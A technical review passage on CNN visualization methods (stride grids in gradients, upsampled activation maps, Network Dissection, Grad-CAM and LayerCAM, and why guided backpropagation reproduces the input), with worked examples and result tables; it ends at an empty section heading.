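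On ImageNet, this design raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the blur. It also raised the share of cases in which two shifted versions of a photograph received the same label, by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Zhang did not examine saliency maps, and added no blur to ResNet-50's first strided convolution, because applying it at every position of the full-size image would take a lot of computation. The backward pass reaches that layer last, so its two-pixel grid can remain. Zhang's version of AlexNet computes the first convolution with a stride of 2 instead of 4, then blurs the result and keeps every second value. Its grid should therefore repeat every two pixels instead of every four.

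Average pooling blurs its input because it takes the mean of each window. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average pooling in ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the gradients contained much less fine detail. With max-pooling, the gradients of untrained networks had about as much fine detail as those of trained ones, which suggests that the architecture causes it. In VGG-16, reducing the stride of max-pooling to 1 also reduced the fine detail, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

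*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) notes that too much blurring reduces accuracy, and proposes a different way of subsampling that gives the same label for every shift. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) argues that earlier remedies leave some aliasing and that the activation functions need changing as well. Both papers aim for stable outputs, which do not guarantee a smooth backward pass. A layer that keeps every second value still sends nothing back to the values it dropped, however well it chooses which to keep.

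In *Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025), networks learned both to classify and to reconstruct small photographs. Replacing max-pooling with stride-2 convolutions removed a checkerboard from the reconstructions, but the main model's classification accuracy fell by about 25%. The network had learned to produce these images, so the result does not mean that strided convolutions would also remove the grid from a gradient.

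### Whether the grid is an error

The grid in a plain gradient can correctly show how sensitive the output is to each pixel. With the filter (1, 2, −1) and a stride of 2, raising an odd-numbered pixel by 1 raises the sum of the outputs by 2, while raising an even-numbered pixel away from the ends doesn't change the sum. The resampled picture shows the same value for both, so using it to predict the effect of changing an even-numbered pixel would give the wrong answer.

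Where a network samples the image also affects what it computes. When Zhang trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 without shifted copies of the training images, the network gave two random shifts of the same photograph the same label only 88.1% of the time. A layer's feature maps moved exactly with the photograph only when the shift was a multiple of the total stride up to that layer.

The deletion scores of Herdt and colleagues also support this side, most clearly with the backward hook. This hook leaves the network unchanged, so the worse score must come from the smoother maps, which were worse at identifying the pixels whose removal did the most damage. The forward hook provides further support. ResNet-34 lost 20 percentage points when every strided convolution after the first averaged over the four positions, so the trained weights depended on which position these layers used. ResNet-50 lost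 only about three points, so the strength of this dependence varies between networks.

Muzellec and colleagues take the opposite view, that the high frequencies are noise. The filtered gradient still predicted the network's response to small changes in the photograph almost as well as the original gradient did. But this result depends on which changes are tested. The two gradients give the same prediction for a smooth change, because the fine waves cancel out. If the change instead alternates from pixel to pixel in step with the grid, the filtered gradient predicts no effect, even if the network responds strongly.

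Their faithfulness scores also combine two tests, insertion and deletion, which did not improve equally. They report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit with and without an effect of filtering. The factor was 11.33 for insertion, which they count as strong evidence, but only 1.79 for deletion. Herdt and colleagues found a similar split, with slightly better insertion for two of their methods and worse deletion for all three. The results probably differ because a map scores well on insertion if it reveals a connected, recognisable piece of the object, but on deletion if it finds the individual pixels the network depends on most.

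The better argument for removing the grid is that it contains no information about what the neuron has learned to detect, which is what someone looking at the picture usually wants to know. If the neuron detects a dog's eye, for example, the grid depends on where the eye lies relative to the sampling positions, not on what the eye looks like. The network's designers fixed those positions before training began.

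The position effect can be removed without giving up exact derivatives. For a grid that repeats every four pixels, one could shift the photograph to all 16 positions within a 4 × 4 block, compute the gradient each time, shift the pictures back and average them. The average is the true gradient of the neuron's mean value over the 16 positions. DeepDream's small shifts of the image between steps have a similar effect, since Odena and colleagues note that they cancel part of the grid. Averaging over all 16 positions takes 16 backward passes, and more if later layers add patterns with longer periods. The method follows from the arithmetic, but an experiment would have to show how good the pictures look.

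The unfiltered gradient is right for questions about single pixels, such as whether a faulty camera sensor or a deliberate change to a few pixels could alter the output. A resampled or shift-averaged picture is easier to read when the question is which part of the photograph excited a neuron, and it omits little that matters as long as nobody draws conclusions from differences between adjacent pixels. The grid is even less worth keeping with the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, because their values are not derivatives.

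## Upsampled activation maps compared with backward-pass pictures

An upsampled activation map is an enlarged feature map from the forward pass, so it cannot contain the grid, which comes from the backward pass. The enlargement usually uses bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted mean of the four nearest values in the map. If two neighbouring neurons are 16 pixels apart and have the values 0 and 8, a pixel a quarter of the way from the first to the second gets 2. The network computed no value for that pixel, so the smooth transitions in the picture come from the interpolation.

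The upsampled map also has to line up with the image. Lecture slides by Krishna and Kusupati (2023) list AlexNet's input as 227 × 227 pixels and its first feature map as 55 neurons wide. Two pooling layers reduce this width to 27 and then 13, so the fifth convolution's maps are 13 × 13. With the usual padding, the receptive fields in these maps are centred at pixels 17, 33, 49 and so on up to 209, counting from 0. Stretching the map from edge to edge of the image would put the first centre at about pixel 8 instead of 17, an error of half a cell that shrinks to zero in the middle.

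### Matching filters with labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used upsampled maps to label filters automatically instead of relying on someone's impression of a few pictures. They compared each filter with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts and whole objects, in a collection of images with labels for most concepts at every pixel. For each filter, they proceeded as follows:

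1. Run all the images through the network and record the filter's feature map for each.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the values in these maps exceed.
3. Enlarge each map, anchored at the centres of the receptive fields, and keep the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both this region and the labelled area, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them, with both counts summed over the images.

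The result is the intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 for a perfect match. Bau and colleagues count a filter as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. Clear detectors score higher, such as the filters for houses (0.142) and dogs (0.216) on the project's website.

In a 13 × 13 map, 0.5% of the values is less than one neuron per image on average, so the region in step 3 is often a blob around one or two neurons. Its IoU depends partly on whether the object is about as large as the blob.

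Human raters judged whether the automatic labels described the patches that activated each filter most. For AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% of the labels and 82% of the human descriptions.

In another *Network Dissection* experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 feature maps of the fifth convolution with random mixtures that contained the same information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that individual filters are more meaningful starting points than arbitrary combinations of them, which matters for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation because they too usually start from a single filter.

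### Adding up maps for one class

A single feature map shows where one filter responded, but not whether this response affected the class score. *Class activation maps* combine all the maps of the last convolution for a chosen class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced them for networks that average each of these maps over its positions and compute the class score from the averages. If Aₖ is map number k, wₖ its weight for the class and Z the number of positions, the score is

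S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), with M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j).

M is the class activation map. Its mean is the class score, so each cell shows exactly how much that position in the last feature maps contributed to the score.

Networks such as AlexNet do not have a single weight for each map, because their fully connected layers treat every position differently. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore replace the weight with the average gradient. If y is the class score,

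αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), and L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j)).

In a network that averages its maps, the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position. The Grad-CAM map then equals the class activation map except for a constant factor and the final ReLU.

In other networks, the averaging can cause errors. Take the small network from the beginning, whose last convolution has two 2 × 2 maps and whose class score is a weighted sum of all eight neurons. The gradients are simply the weights. Suppose they average 0.25 for map 1 and −0.2 for map 2:

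| Position | Map 1 value | Map 1 weight | Map 2 value | Map 2 weight | True contribution | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM highlights the bottom left, although the neuron there lowers the class score. Map 1 raises the score on average, and Grad-CAM applies this average even where the map lowers the score.

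Grad-CAM shows a coarse region that changes with the class, while guided backpropagation shows fine detail but changes little with the class. *Guided Grad-CAM* enlarges the Grad-CAM map to image size and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation picture. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the deconvnet in place of guided backpropagation and got similar results, but with artefacts and generally more noise.

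"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" reports a test in which people looked at pictures made from photographs containing two labelled kinds of object, and said which class each picture was meant to explain. They were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. In a Guided Grad-CAM picture, Grad-CAM supplies only the region, and guided backpropagation supplies the detail inside it. If the picture for "tiger cat" shows stripes, the stripes lie in a region that mattered for the class, but the network may have used something else in that region.

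### What a bright cell leaves open

Each cell of a 13 × 13 activation map covers about 17 × 17 pixels, or roughly 300 in total, of a photograph about 224 pixels wide. Selvaraju and colleagues give the size of AlexNet's map as 14 × 14, and *Receptive field calculation* (2017) gives 12 × 12, but the cells would still be 16 to 19 pixels wide.

The receptive field of a neuron in the fifth convolution is much larger, at 163 pixels across. Up to 26,569 pixels can affect the neuron, which is about 90 times as many as its cell covers and more than half of the photograph. If the neuron responds to a dog's ear near the upper edge of its receptive field, the upsampled map puts the bright spot at the centre, up to 80 pixels below the ear. Errors this large should be rare, because pixels near the centre usually have more influence, but you can't tell from the map when one has occurred. A backward pass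 follows the connections that were active, so it can put the signal on the ear itself.

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how well these locations match real object parts. They used photographs with labelled parts, such as wheels and ears, and a version of AlexNet trained to detect objects. For each part, they took the best filter in the fifth convolutional layer and treated the receptive fields at the peaks of its feature map as detections. The mean average precision was only 6.1, where a perfect detector scores 100. It rose to 19.0 when they trained a correction that moved and resized each box. Because the correction changes position, size and shape together, the gain does not show how much of the error came from position alone.

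Blur can also make a filter look more meaningful than it is. If a filter responds to a patch of fur on a cat's forehead, the enlarged map may highlight the entire head, and a viewer might think the filter detects heads. Oramas and colleagues suggest that this may be why an earlier study of activation maps found filters for recognisable parts, and refer readers to Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues do show that such filters are less common than people had thought. Even with the correction and the best combination of filters, only 34 of 105 parts had a reasonably reliable detector. Human annotators judged that, for an average kind of object, 7% of the filters responded to a part. Most filters did not respond consistently to anything the annotators could name.

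Blur can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues mainly criticise Zeiler and Fergus, and Simonyan and colleagues, who used backward passes. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suspect that the filters people notice are unusual. Recognising each kind of object depends mostly on about nine filters, and 40% of these respond to a part. Someone who looks only at important filters will therefore find parts much more often than someone who looks at all of them, whether the pictures are sharp or blurred.

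A fully connected neuron outputs a single number, not a feature map, so upsampling its activation would give only a uniform image. A backward pass can still start from the neuron.

### Choosing which filters to show

A network has hundreds or thousands of filters, so someone who wants to explain a prediction has to choose a few. Oramas and colleagues make this choice with a sparse linear fit. For each training image, they reduce every feature map to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values. They rescale these numbers within each layer, so that layers with many filters do not dominate, and join them into one long list per image. Let X hold these lists as columns and let L hold the correct labels, with a 1 for each class an image belongs to and a 0 for the others. They then look for the weights W that minimise

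‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖²,

where the absolute values of the weights for each class may add up to at most µ. This limit forces most of the weights to zero, so only a small set of filters remains for each class. They set µ to 10. For a new photograph, they multiply each filter's number by its weight for the predicted class and make pictures of the filters with the largest products.

The fit finds filters whose activity predicts the label, but the network might not depend on them. To check, Oramas and colleagues switched off the selected filters and measured accuracy again. On all four datasets, accuracy fell further than when they switched off randomly chosen filters from the same layers.

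It fell most when the selection could include fully connected layers. They conclude that these layers contain important information, which methods limited to convolutional layers would miss. This is plausible, but on two of the four datasets the selection from all layers also contained more filters, 46 instead of 28 and 248 instead of 180. Removing more of the network could explain part of the larger drop on those two.

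For filters in VGG-F, they then compared upsampled maps, guided backpropagation, and guided backpropagation with the resampled backward pass that weakens the grid. The layer numbering again includes ReLUs, normalisation and pooling.

| Layer | Upsampled map | Guided backpropagation | Resampled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 21 | Available | Visible grid | Weaker grid |
| 15 of 21 | Rough, covers a large area | Detailed | Detailed |
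| 20 of 21, fully connected | Not available | Available | Available |

This comparison relies on looking at examples. The occlusion test, which covered the brightest 30% of each picture, compared the resampled version only with ordinary guided backpropagation, so it doesn't apply here.

### Flowers with a known answer

To get an objective score, Oramas and colleagues needed images in which they knew what distinguished the classes. They created a collection called an8Flower from a 3D model of a plant. In the 6-class set, the colour of one part of the plant defines the class. In the 12-class set, the class depends on both the colour and which part has it, the flower or the stem. They rendered each class from 40 angles, then cropped and rotated the results to get 1,000 images. For every image, a mask marks the part that distinguishes the class.

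They trained a small network with five convolutional layers on each set. They then kept the pixels of each picture above a threshold, calculated the IoU with the mask, and repeated this for a range of thresholds. The score is the area under the resulting curve, in percent. The table gives the mean over five training and test splits, with the spread:

| Method | 6 classes | 12 classes |
|---|---|---|
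| Upsampled activation map, selected filters | 16.8 ± 2.63 | 16.1 ± 1.30 |
| Guided backpropagation, selected filters | 21.3 ± 0.77 | 21.9 ± 0.72 |
| Resampled guided backpropagation, selected filters | 22.5 ± 0.82 | 23.2 ± 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 ± 0.25 | 14.8 ± 0.16 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 ± 0.61 | 19.4 ± 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.6 ± 0.57 | 14.6 ± 0.12 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 19.6 ± 0.65 | 19.7 ± 0.27 |

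Grad-CAM++ is a 2018 extension of Grad-CAM that gives individual neurons their own weights. The scores look low partly because they average over all thresholds. Each higher threshold removes more of the correct region, so even a picture that is black outside the mask scores only about 50 if its values inside the mask are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The first three methods in the table use the same selection procedure. On the 6-class set, resampled guided backpropagation beats the upsampled map by 5.7 points, of which 4.5 come from replacing the map with guided backpropagation and 1.2 from the resampling. On the 12-class set, the improvement is 7.1 points, with 5.8 from guided backpropagation and 1.3 from the resampling. So about four fifths of the improvement comes from switching to guided backpropagation rather than from removing the grid.

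The gain from resampling is larger than the spread of either method and appears in both sets, so it is probably real. But resampling also blurs the picture slightly and fills the gaps between bright pixels. This raises the IoU with a solid mask even if the filled pixels did not matter to the network.

These three methods are harder to compare with Grad-CAM, because the sparse fit uses the training labels to find the filters that predict each class and Grad-CAM has no such step. Oramas and colleagues acknowledge both this and the need to choose an extra setting, µ. Better filters could account for some or all of the resampled version's 2.6-point lead over Guided Grad-CAM on the 6-class set. A fair test would use the same filter selection in both methods or omit it from both.

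The Grad-CAM methods can be compared with one another because none of them uses the selection. Multiplying the coarse map by guided backpropagation raised the score by 2.4 to 5.1 points, which confirms that pixel detail helps on these images. The gain was larger on the 12-class set, probably because a blob that covers a flower reasonably well is much too wide for a stem.

These scores have three limitations. The selection can pick fully connected neurons, which have no upsampled map, and Oramas and colleagues do not explain how they scored such cases. All 1,000 images of a class come from 40 renderings, so the spreads probably understate how much the scores would vary with new plants. The mask marks the whole coloured part, but a network could identify the colour from a few of its pixels, and a picture that correctly marked only those pixels would score badly.

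### When coarse maps score higher

The coarse maps locate objects more accurately than gradient saliency maps in the ImageNet localisation task, where a method has to draw a box around the object. With VGG-16 and five guesses per image, Selvaraju and colleagues report an error of 46.41% for Grad-CAM and 51.46% for the gradient saliency map. For the GoogLeNet network, *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* reports 43.00% for class activation maps and 50.55% for the gradient, although the class activation maps required a modified network. Neither comparison includes guided backpropagation.

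A box has to enclose the whole object, so a broad blob is an advantage, but coarser maps are not always better. To make their class activation maps, the researchers removed several layers from GoogLeNet, which left it with larger final feature maps. The original network, with its smaller maps, classified the images more accurately but had a higher localisation error, 49.34%.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared each method with occlusion maps, made by sliding a patch over the photograph as Zeiler and Fergus did. The rank correlations over 2,510 photographs were all low, at 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network. But occlusion maps are coarse, because the patch hides many pixels at once, so the test favours pictures with a similar resolution.

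A coarse map weighted by class is better for finding the object that led to a prediction, while a backward pass is better for finding which small structure excited a particular filter. Of the two, only a backward pass works for a fully connected neuron.

### Maps from several layers

Lower layers have larger feature maps, so adding their maps could make the picture sharper without continuing the backward pass to the pixels. However, Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's maps distinguish classes much less well in lower layers. An edge filter may respond all over a photograph and support the class in one place but not in another, so a single average weight represents its effect poorly.

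LayerCAM, a later method, multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's own gradient instead of the average gradient, and replaces negative gradients with zero. In the 2 × 2 example, this gives 3.2 at the top left and 0 everywhere else, so the map no longer highlights the bottom left.

*Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (Sun, Dalton and colleagues, 2025) extended LayerCAM to three dimensions and merged the maps from all five convolutional layers of a network that estimated people's age from brain scans. The scans showed how closely activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, matched activity elsewhere in the brain. For 708 people aged 36 to 90, the network's estimates were wrong by 7.30 years on average.

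The merged maps assign a value to every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. They highlighted several regions that earlier research had linked to ageing, such as the posterior cingulate cortex. They did not simply follow the strongest values in the input. They highlighted the cuneus, at the back of the brain, despite its weak connection with the hippocampus, and did not highlight a part of the prefrontal cortex with a strong connection. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps reflect what the network had learned about age. This evidence supports the merged maps as a whole but does not show what the lower layers contributed.

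Combining layers can also bring back some of the unevenness that upsampled maps avoid. The gradient for a lower layer passes back through the pooling or strided convolutions above it. In Sun and colleagues' network, max-pooling follows every convolution. If its windows are 2 × 2 × 2 voxels and do not overlap, at most one voxel in eight in each of the first layer's feature maps receives a gradient. Adding many feature maps together fills some of these gaps, and averaging over many people, as Sun and colleagues did, smooths the picture further.

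### Cost and coverage

All these methods need little computation. An upsampled map needs one forward pass, and Grad-CAM adds a backward pass that stops at the chosen convolution. The resampled version of guided backpropagation needs more computation at strided layers, because the enlarged signal has more values, about 16 times as many at a stride of 4.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that gradient and activation methods are efficient but do not directly measure how the output depends on parts of the image. The methods that now do best on insertion and deletion tests cover regions of the image and run the network again. The basic version adds one region at a time, trying every remaining region at each step. With the 64 regions that Gu and colleagues use, a full ranking takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes.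 In a 224 × 224 image, each region would average 784 pixels, more than twice the area of a cell in AlexNet's fifth convolution. These methods measure each region's effect directly, but they show even less detail than an upsampled map.

The table compares the methods for a network such as AlexNet.

| Method | Detail | Grid | Layers covered | Class sensitivity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampled activation map | Cells of about 17 pixels in the fifth convolution | None | Convolution and pooling | None, as it shows one filter | One forward pass |
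| Class activation map | As above | None | Last convolution only | High | One forward pass, but may require changing and retraining the network |
| Grad-CAM | As above | None visible at the last convolution | Convolutions, but poor in lower layers | High | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |
| LayerCAM, several layers merged | Finer, from the lower layers | Possible | All convolutions | Through the gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
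| Guided backpropagation | Single pixels | Often visible for lower layers | All, including fully connected | Low | One forward and one backward pass |
| Resampled guided backpropagation | Single pixels, slightly blurred | Weak | All, including fully connected | Low, unless the filters are selected by class | As above, with more computation at strided layers |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Single pixels within a coarse region | As in guided backpropagation | Starts from a class score | High for the region, low for the detail | One forward pass, one full and one partial backward pass |

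## Why the pictures resemble the input image

Guided backpropagation outlines the objects in a photograph in fine detail, but the outlines hardly change when the backward pass starts from a different class score. Two papers offer an explanation. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, found that the information the backward pass takes from the photograph shapes the picture far more than the choice of neuron does. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that in a network with random weights, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the photograph.

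### What the backward pass takes from the photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi describe all the backward methods with one scheme. In the forward pass, a layer turns its input x into an output y and stores some extra information r. Its reverse layer takes the returning signal and r, and produces a signal of the same shape as x. They call r the bottleneck information because it usually contains much less information than x.

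For a convolution, r is empty. For a ReLU it is the forward mask, and for max-pooling it is the switches. The backward mask depends only on the returning signal, so it requires no stored information.

A backward method can include or omit each of the two masks, and it can unpool with the switches or simply put each value at the centre of its window. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried all eight combinations on a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active neuron in the last pooling layer. With the switches, they got these results:

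| Masks at each ReLU | Method | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | No common name | No clear edges |
| Forward | Gradient | Fuzzy, no clear edges |
| Backward | Deconvnet | Clear edges |
| Both | Guided backpropagation | Sharpest edges |

Leaving out the switches made the pictures only slightly less clear. With both masks and no switches, the picture was arguably crisper than the deconvnet's picture with switches. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that sharpness comes mainly from the backward mask, then from the forward mask, and last from the switches. They attribute the backward mask's importance to polarity, as the mask ensures that the returning signal and the activation never have opposite signs.

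This ranking is compatible with *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, where choosing the pooling positions at random destroyed almost all the structure in a deconvnet picture. The deconvnet has no forward mask, so its only information about where things are in the photograph comes from the switches.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how much information the masks and switches contain. They trained networks to reconstruct photographs from another network's output together with its masks, its switches or both. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with switches alone than with masks alone, and using both reduced it by a further 15%. So the switches contain more information about the photograph, although the masks do more to sharpen the pictures. A trained network can learn to make full use of the switches, whereas in a backward pass a switch only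 moves a signal within a small window and a mask can remove the signal.

Masks and switches record where neurons fired but not how strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare them to the phases of the waves in a Fourier transform. A wave's phase determines where its crests lie, and its amplitude is its strength. If you keep the phases of a photograph and replace the amplitudes with random numbers, you can still recognise the edges.

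### Changing the neuron but not the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus stressed that their pictures were "not just crops of input images" but revealed the structures in each patch that stimulate a feature map. But Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that the procedure specifies the neuron twice, directly through the starting signal and indirectly through the photograph, which Zeiler and Fergus chose because it excited the neuron strongly. The same applies to *Striving for Simplicity*, which shows guided backpropagation pictures for filters in the sixth and ninth convolutional layers, using the ten patches that excite each filter most. The pictures for two filters would differ even if the starting neuron had no effect, because the patches differ.

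To separate the two influences, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept its masks and switches fixed. They then started the backward pass from the most active neuron, from another neuron chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all neurons in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially for the class scores, though they were somewhat more distinct for the last pooling layer.

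The pictures for the last pooling layer also covered a smaller area than those for the class scores, but only because neurons in that layer have smaller receptive fields. The smaller area is not evidence that the neuron had picked out part of the photograph, since a network with random filters gave a picture with a similar extent.

The bottleneck information does include where the photograph's main object is. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the pictures for the highest class score to start a colour-based segmentation of 4,276 ImageNet photographs, and compared the results with hand-drawn outlines. With AlexNet, the mean IoU was 57.1% for the gradient, 55.6% for the guided rule and 48.3% for the deconvnet. A fixed blob, the same for every photograph, reached 46.3%. The deconvnet, which doesn't use the forward mask, did little better than the blob, so the mask seems necessary for finding the object.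 However, the segmentation step contributed a lot to these results, and it seemed to work better with diffuse maps than with sharp ones.

### A network with random weights

Nie and colleagues explain the resemblance mathematically. They start with one convolution, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. Let yⱼ be patch number j of the photograph, wᵢ filter number i, and V(i, j, k) the weight from the neuron for filter i and patch j to class k. The class score is

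f_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ V(i, j, k) · ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ).

All the weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. The network is untrained, so its weights contain no information about cats or dogs.

A backward pass from class k brings the signal V(i, j, k) to each neuron. Guided backpropagation keeps this signal if it is positive and the neuron fired. Patch j then receives the sum

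Σᵢ max(V(i, j, k), 0) · wᵢ · [wᵢ · yⱼ > 0].

With many filters, this sum is close to the number of filters times the average term. The two factors are independent, so one can average them separately:

1. The average of max(V, 0) is c/√(2π), a positive number that is the same for every class.
2. The filters that fire all point to the same side as the patch. Their components in other directions cancel out on average, so the average of wᵢ · [wᵢ · yⱼ > 0] is c/√(2π) times yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖, which is the patch scaled to length 1.

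Each patch therefore receives a scaled copy of itself. Adding up the overlapping copies gives approximately the photograph, whichever class the pass started from.

The gradient keeps both positive and negative values of V, so the first average is 0. The deconvnet uses every filter, whether or not it fired, so the second average is 0. In both cases only random noise is left.

A patch of two pixels, (2, 1), shows all three cases. Take four filters and let each occur twice, once with a weight of +1 to the class score and once with −1:

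| Filter | Input to the ReLU | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 5 | (1, 3) − (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (3, −1) | 5 | (3, −1) − (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| (−1, −3) | −5 | 0 | (−1, −3) | 0 |
| (−3, 1) | −5 | 0 | (−3, 1) | 0 |
| Sum | | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) |

For the patch (2, 1), guided backpropagation returns (4, 2), exactly twice the patch. A second class with the signs of all the weights reversed would give the same result. But four filters are too few to reproduce the proportions of every patch. For the patch (1, 2), the same two filters fire and the sum is again (4, 2), which has the wrong proportions.

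The number of filters needed grows in proportion to the number of weights in each filter. Nie and colleagues estimate that for 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, at most about a thousand filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1.

### Simplifications in the proof

The proof treats all patch vectors as having the same length, so scaling them to length 1 doesn't change their relative strengths. In a real photograph, a faint texture has a much shorter patch vector than a bold edge, and the scaling would make them equally strong. The result should therefore look like the photograph with more even local contrast.

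The proof also assumes that every pixel lies in the same number of patches. But with 7 × 7 filters and a stride of 2, which Nie and colleagues used in their experiments, a pixel lies in 16, 12 or 9 patches, as in Zeiler and Fergus's first layer. Without the assumption of equal counts, the theorem predicts the photograph multiplied by the grid, a pattern that repeats every two pixels.

For deeper networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signals reaching the first convolution still behave like independent random numbers with mean 0, provided the layers are wide. The same averages then apply.

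### Convolutional and fully connected networks

To test the theorem, Nie and colleagues applied the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation to a photograph of a tabby cat, using two networks with random weights. One was a convolutional network with 256 filters, and the other had a fully connected hidden layer of 4,096 neurons. Only guided backpropagation in the convolutional network produced a recognisable cat. The other five combinations produced noise.

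This fits the theorem, because a neuron in the fully connected layer has a weight for each of the 150,528 values in the image, not just for the 147 values in a patch. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a smaller image of 64 × 64 pixels, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than the convolutional network with 64 filters. Nie and colleagues conclude that local connections and the backward mask are main causes of the clear pictures.

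The convolutional and fully connected networks both have roughly five hidden neurons per input value. In the convolutional network, each of the 64 filters has a neuron at 109 × 109 positions, which makes about 760,000 neurons. By the averaging argument, the two networks' pictures should have about the same amount of noise per pixel. The convolutional picture may look better partly because it has twelve times as many pixels, which makes shapes easier to recognise through the noise. Local connections still matter a lot in practice, because the convolutional network's neurons need only 9,408 filter weights, compared with 860 million weights in the fully connected layer.

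### Max-pooling and texture-like patterns

Samek, Binder and colleagues had already observed in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) that without pooling layers, the deconvnet shows average features instead of anything specific to the image. Nie and colleagues explain that with pooling, the switches rarely point to a silent neuron, so they have almost the same effect as the forward mask and the deconvnet behaves like guided backpropagation.

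Adding max-pooling to the random three-layer network turned the deconvnet's noise into a recognisable cat but hardly affected the other two methods. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph.

But the deconvnet's pictures also contained texture-like patterns that guided backpropagation did not produce. Nie and colleagues suggest two possible causes, both cases where the switches differ from the forward mask. A switch may point to a neuron that did not fire, or a neuron may fire without being the maximum in its window. Only the first can explain the difference between the methods, because neither method sends a signal to neurons that are not the maximum. When no neuron in a window fires, the deconvnet still sends the signal to one of them and so draws the pattern of a filter that did not match the photograph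 there, while guided backpropagation blocks the signal.

In a smooth area such as a sky, neighbouring patches are nearly the same, so the neurons in a window tend to be inactive together. The textures should therefore be strongest there, though Nie and colleagues did not test this.

The textures are different from the stride grid. VGG-16 has no convolutions with a stride above 1, so its textures must have another cause. The forward mask should also remove the textures, whereas the grid still appears in guided backpropagation, which applies that mask. The textures can still look like the grid, because all values in a silent window are zero and the software has to break the tie. If it always picks the same corner, the unwanted stamps land at regular intervals.

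Nie and colleagues also report grid-like textures in ResNet-50, which they tentatively attribute to its skip connections. Strided convolutions are a more likely cause, because ResNet-50 has several and VGG-16 has none. Herdt and colleagues kept all the skip connections in residual networks and still made the gradient maps smoother by changing only how the backward pass handles strided convolutions.

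### What changes with trained weights

The theorem assumes that filters point in all directions equally often, but trained filters don't. Many first-layer filters detect edges, for example, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them. Nie and colleagues call the set of such patches a "dead zone". Guided backpropagation leaves these patches out, and higher layers filter out more, so the researchers describe the result as partial image recovery.

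An experiment on VGG-16 tested this by loading the trained weights only up to a chosen layer and leaving the later layers random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more of the photograph disappeared from the picture. Once the trained weights reached the fifth and last block of convolutions, loading them into the remaining layers made almost no difference.

In a second version, they loaded trained weights into every layer except one, which they left random. The picture was blurred when the random layer was the first convolution. It was clean but contained much of the background when the random layer was in the third block, and clean with no background when it was in the fifth.

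These experiments help to separate the effects of different layers, which is impossible from a single finished picture. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) raises this problem for methods that reconstruct the whole image, including the deconvnet, because their results mix the contributions of all the layers along the way.

Their explanation for the fully connected layers is weaker. They show that two neurons in the first fully connected layer have almost the same histogram of incoming weights, and infer that both give almost the same picture. But two neurons can have the same set of weights in a different arrangement and respond to different things. The inference holds only if the arrangement averages out, as it does with random weights. So for trained networks, the claim that the class hardly matters depends on experiments.

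### Pictures for different classes

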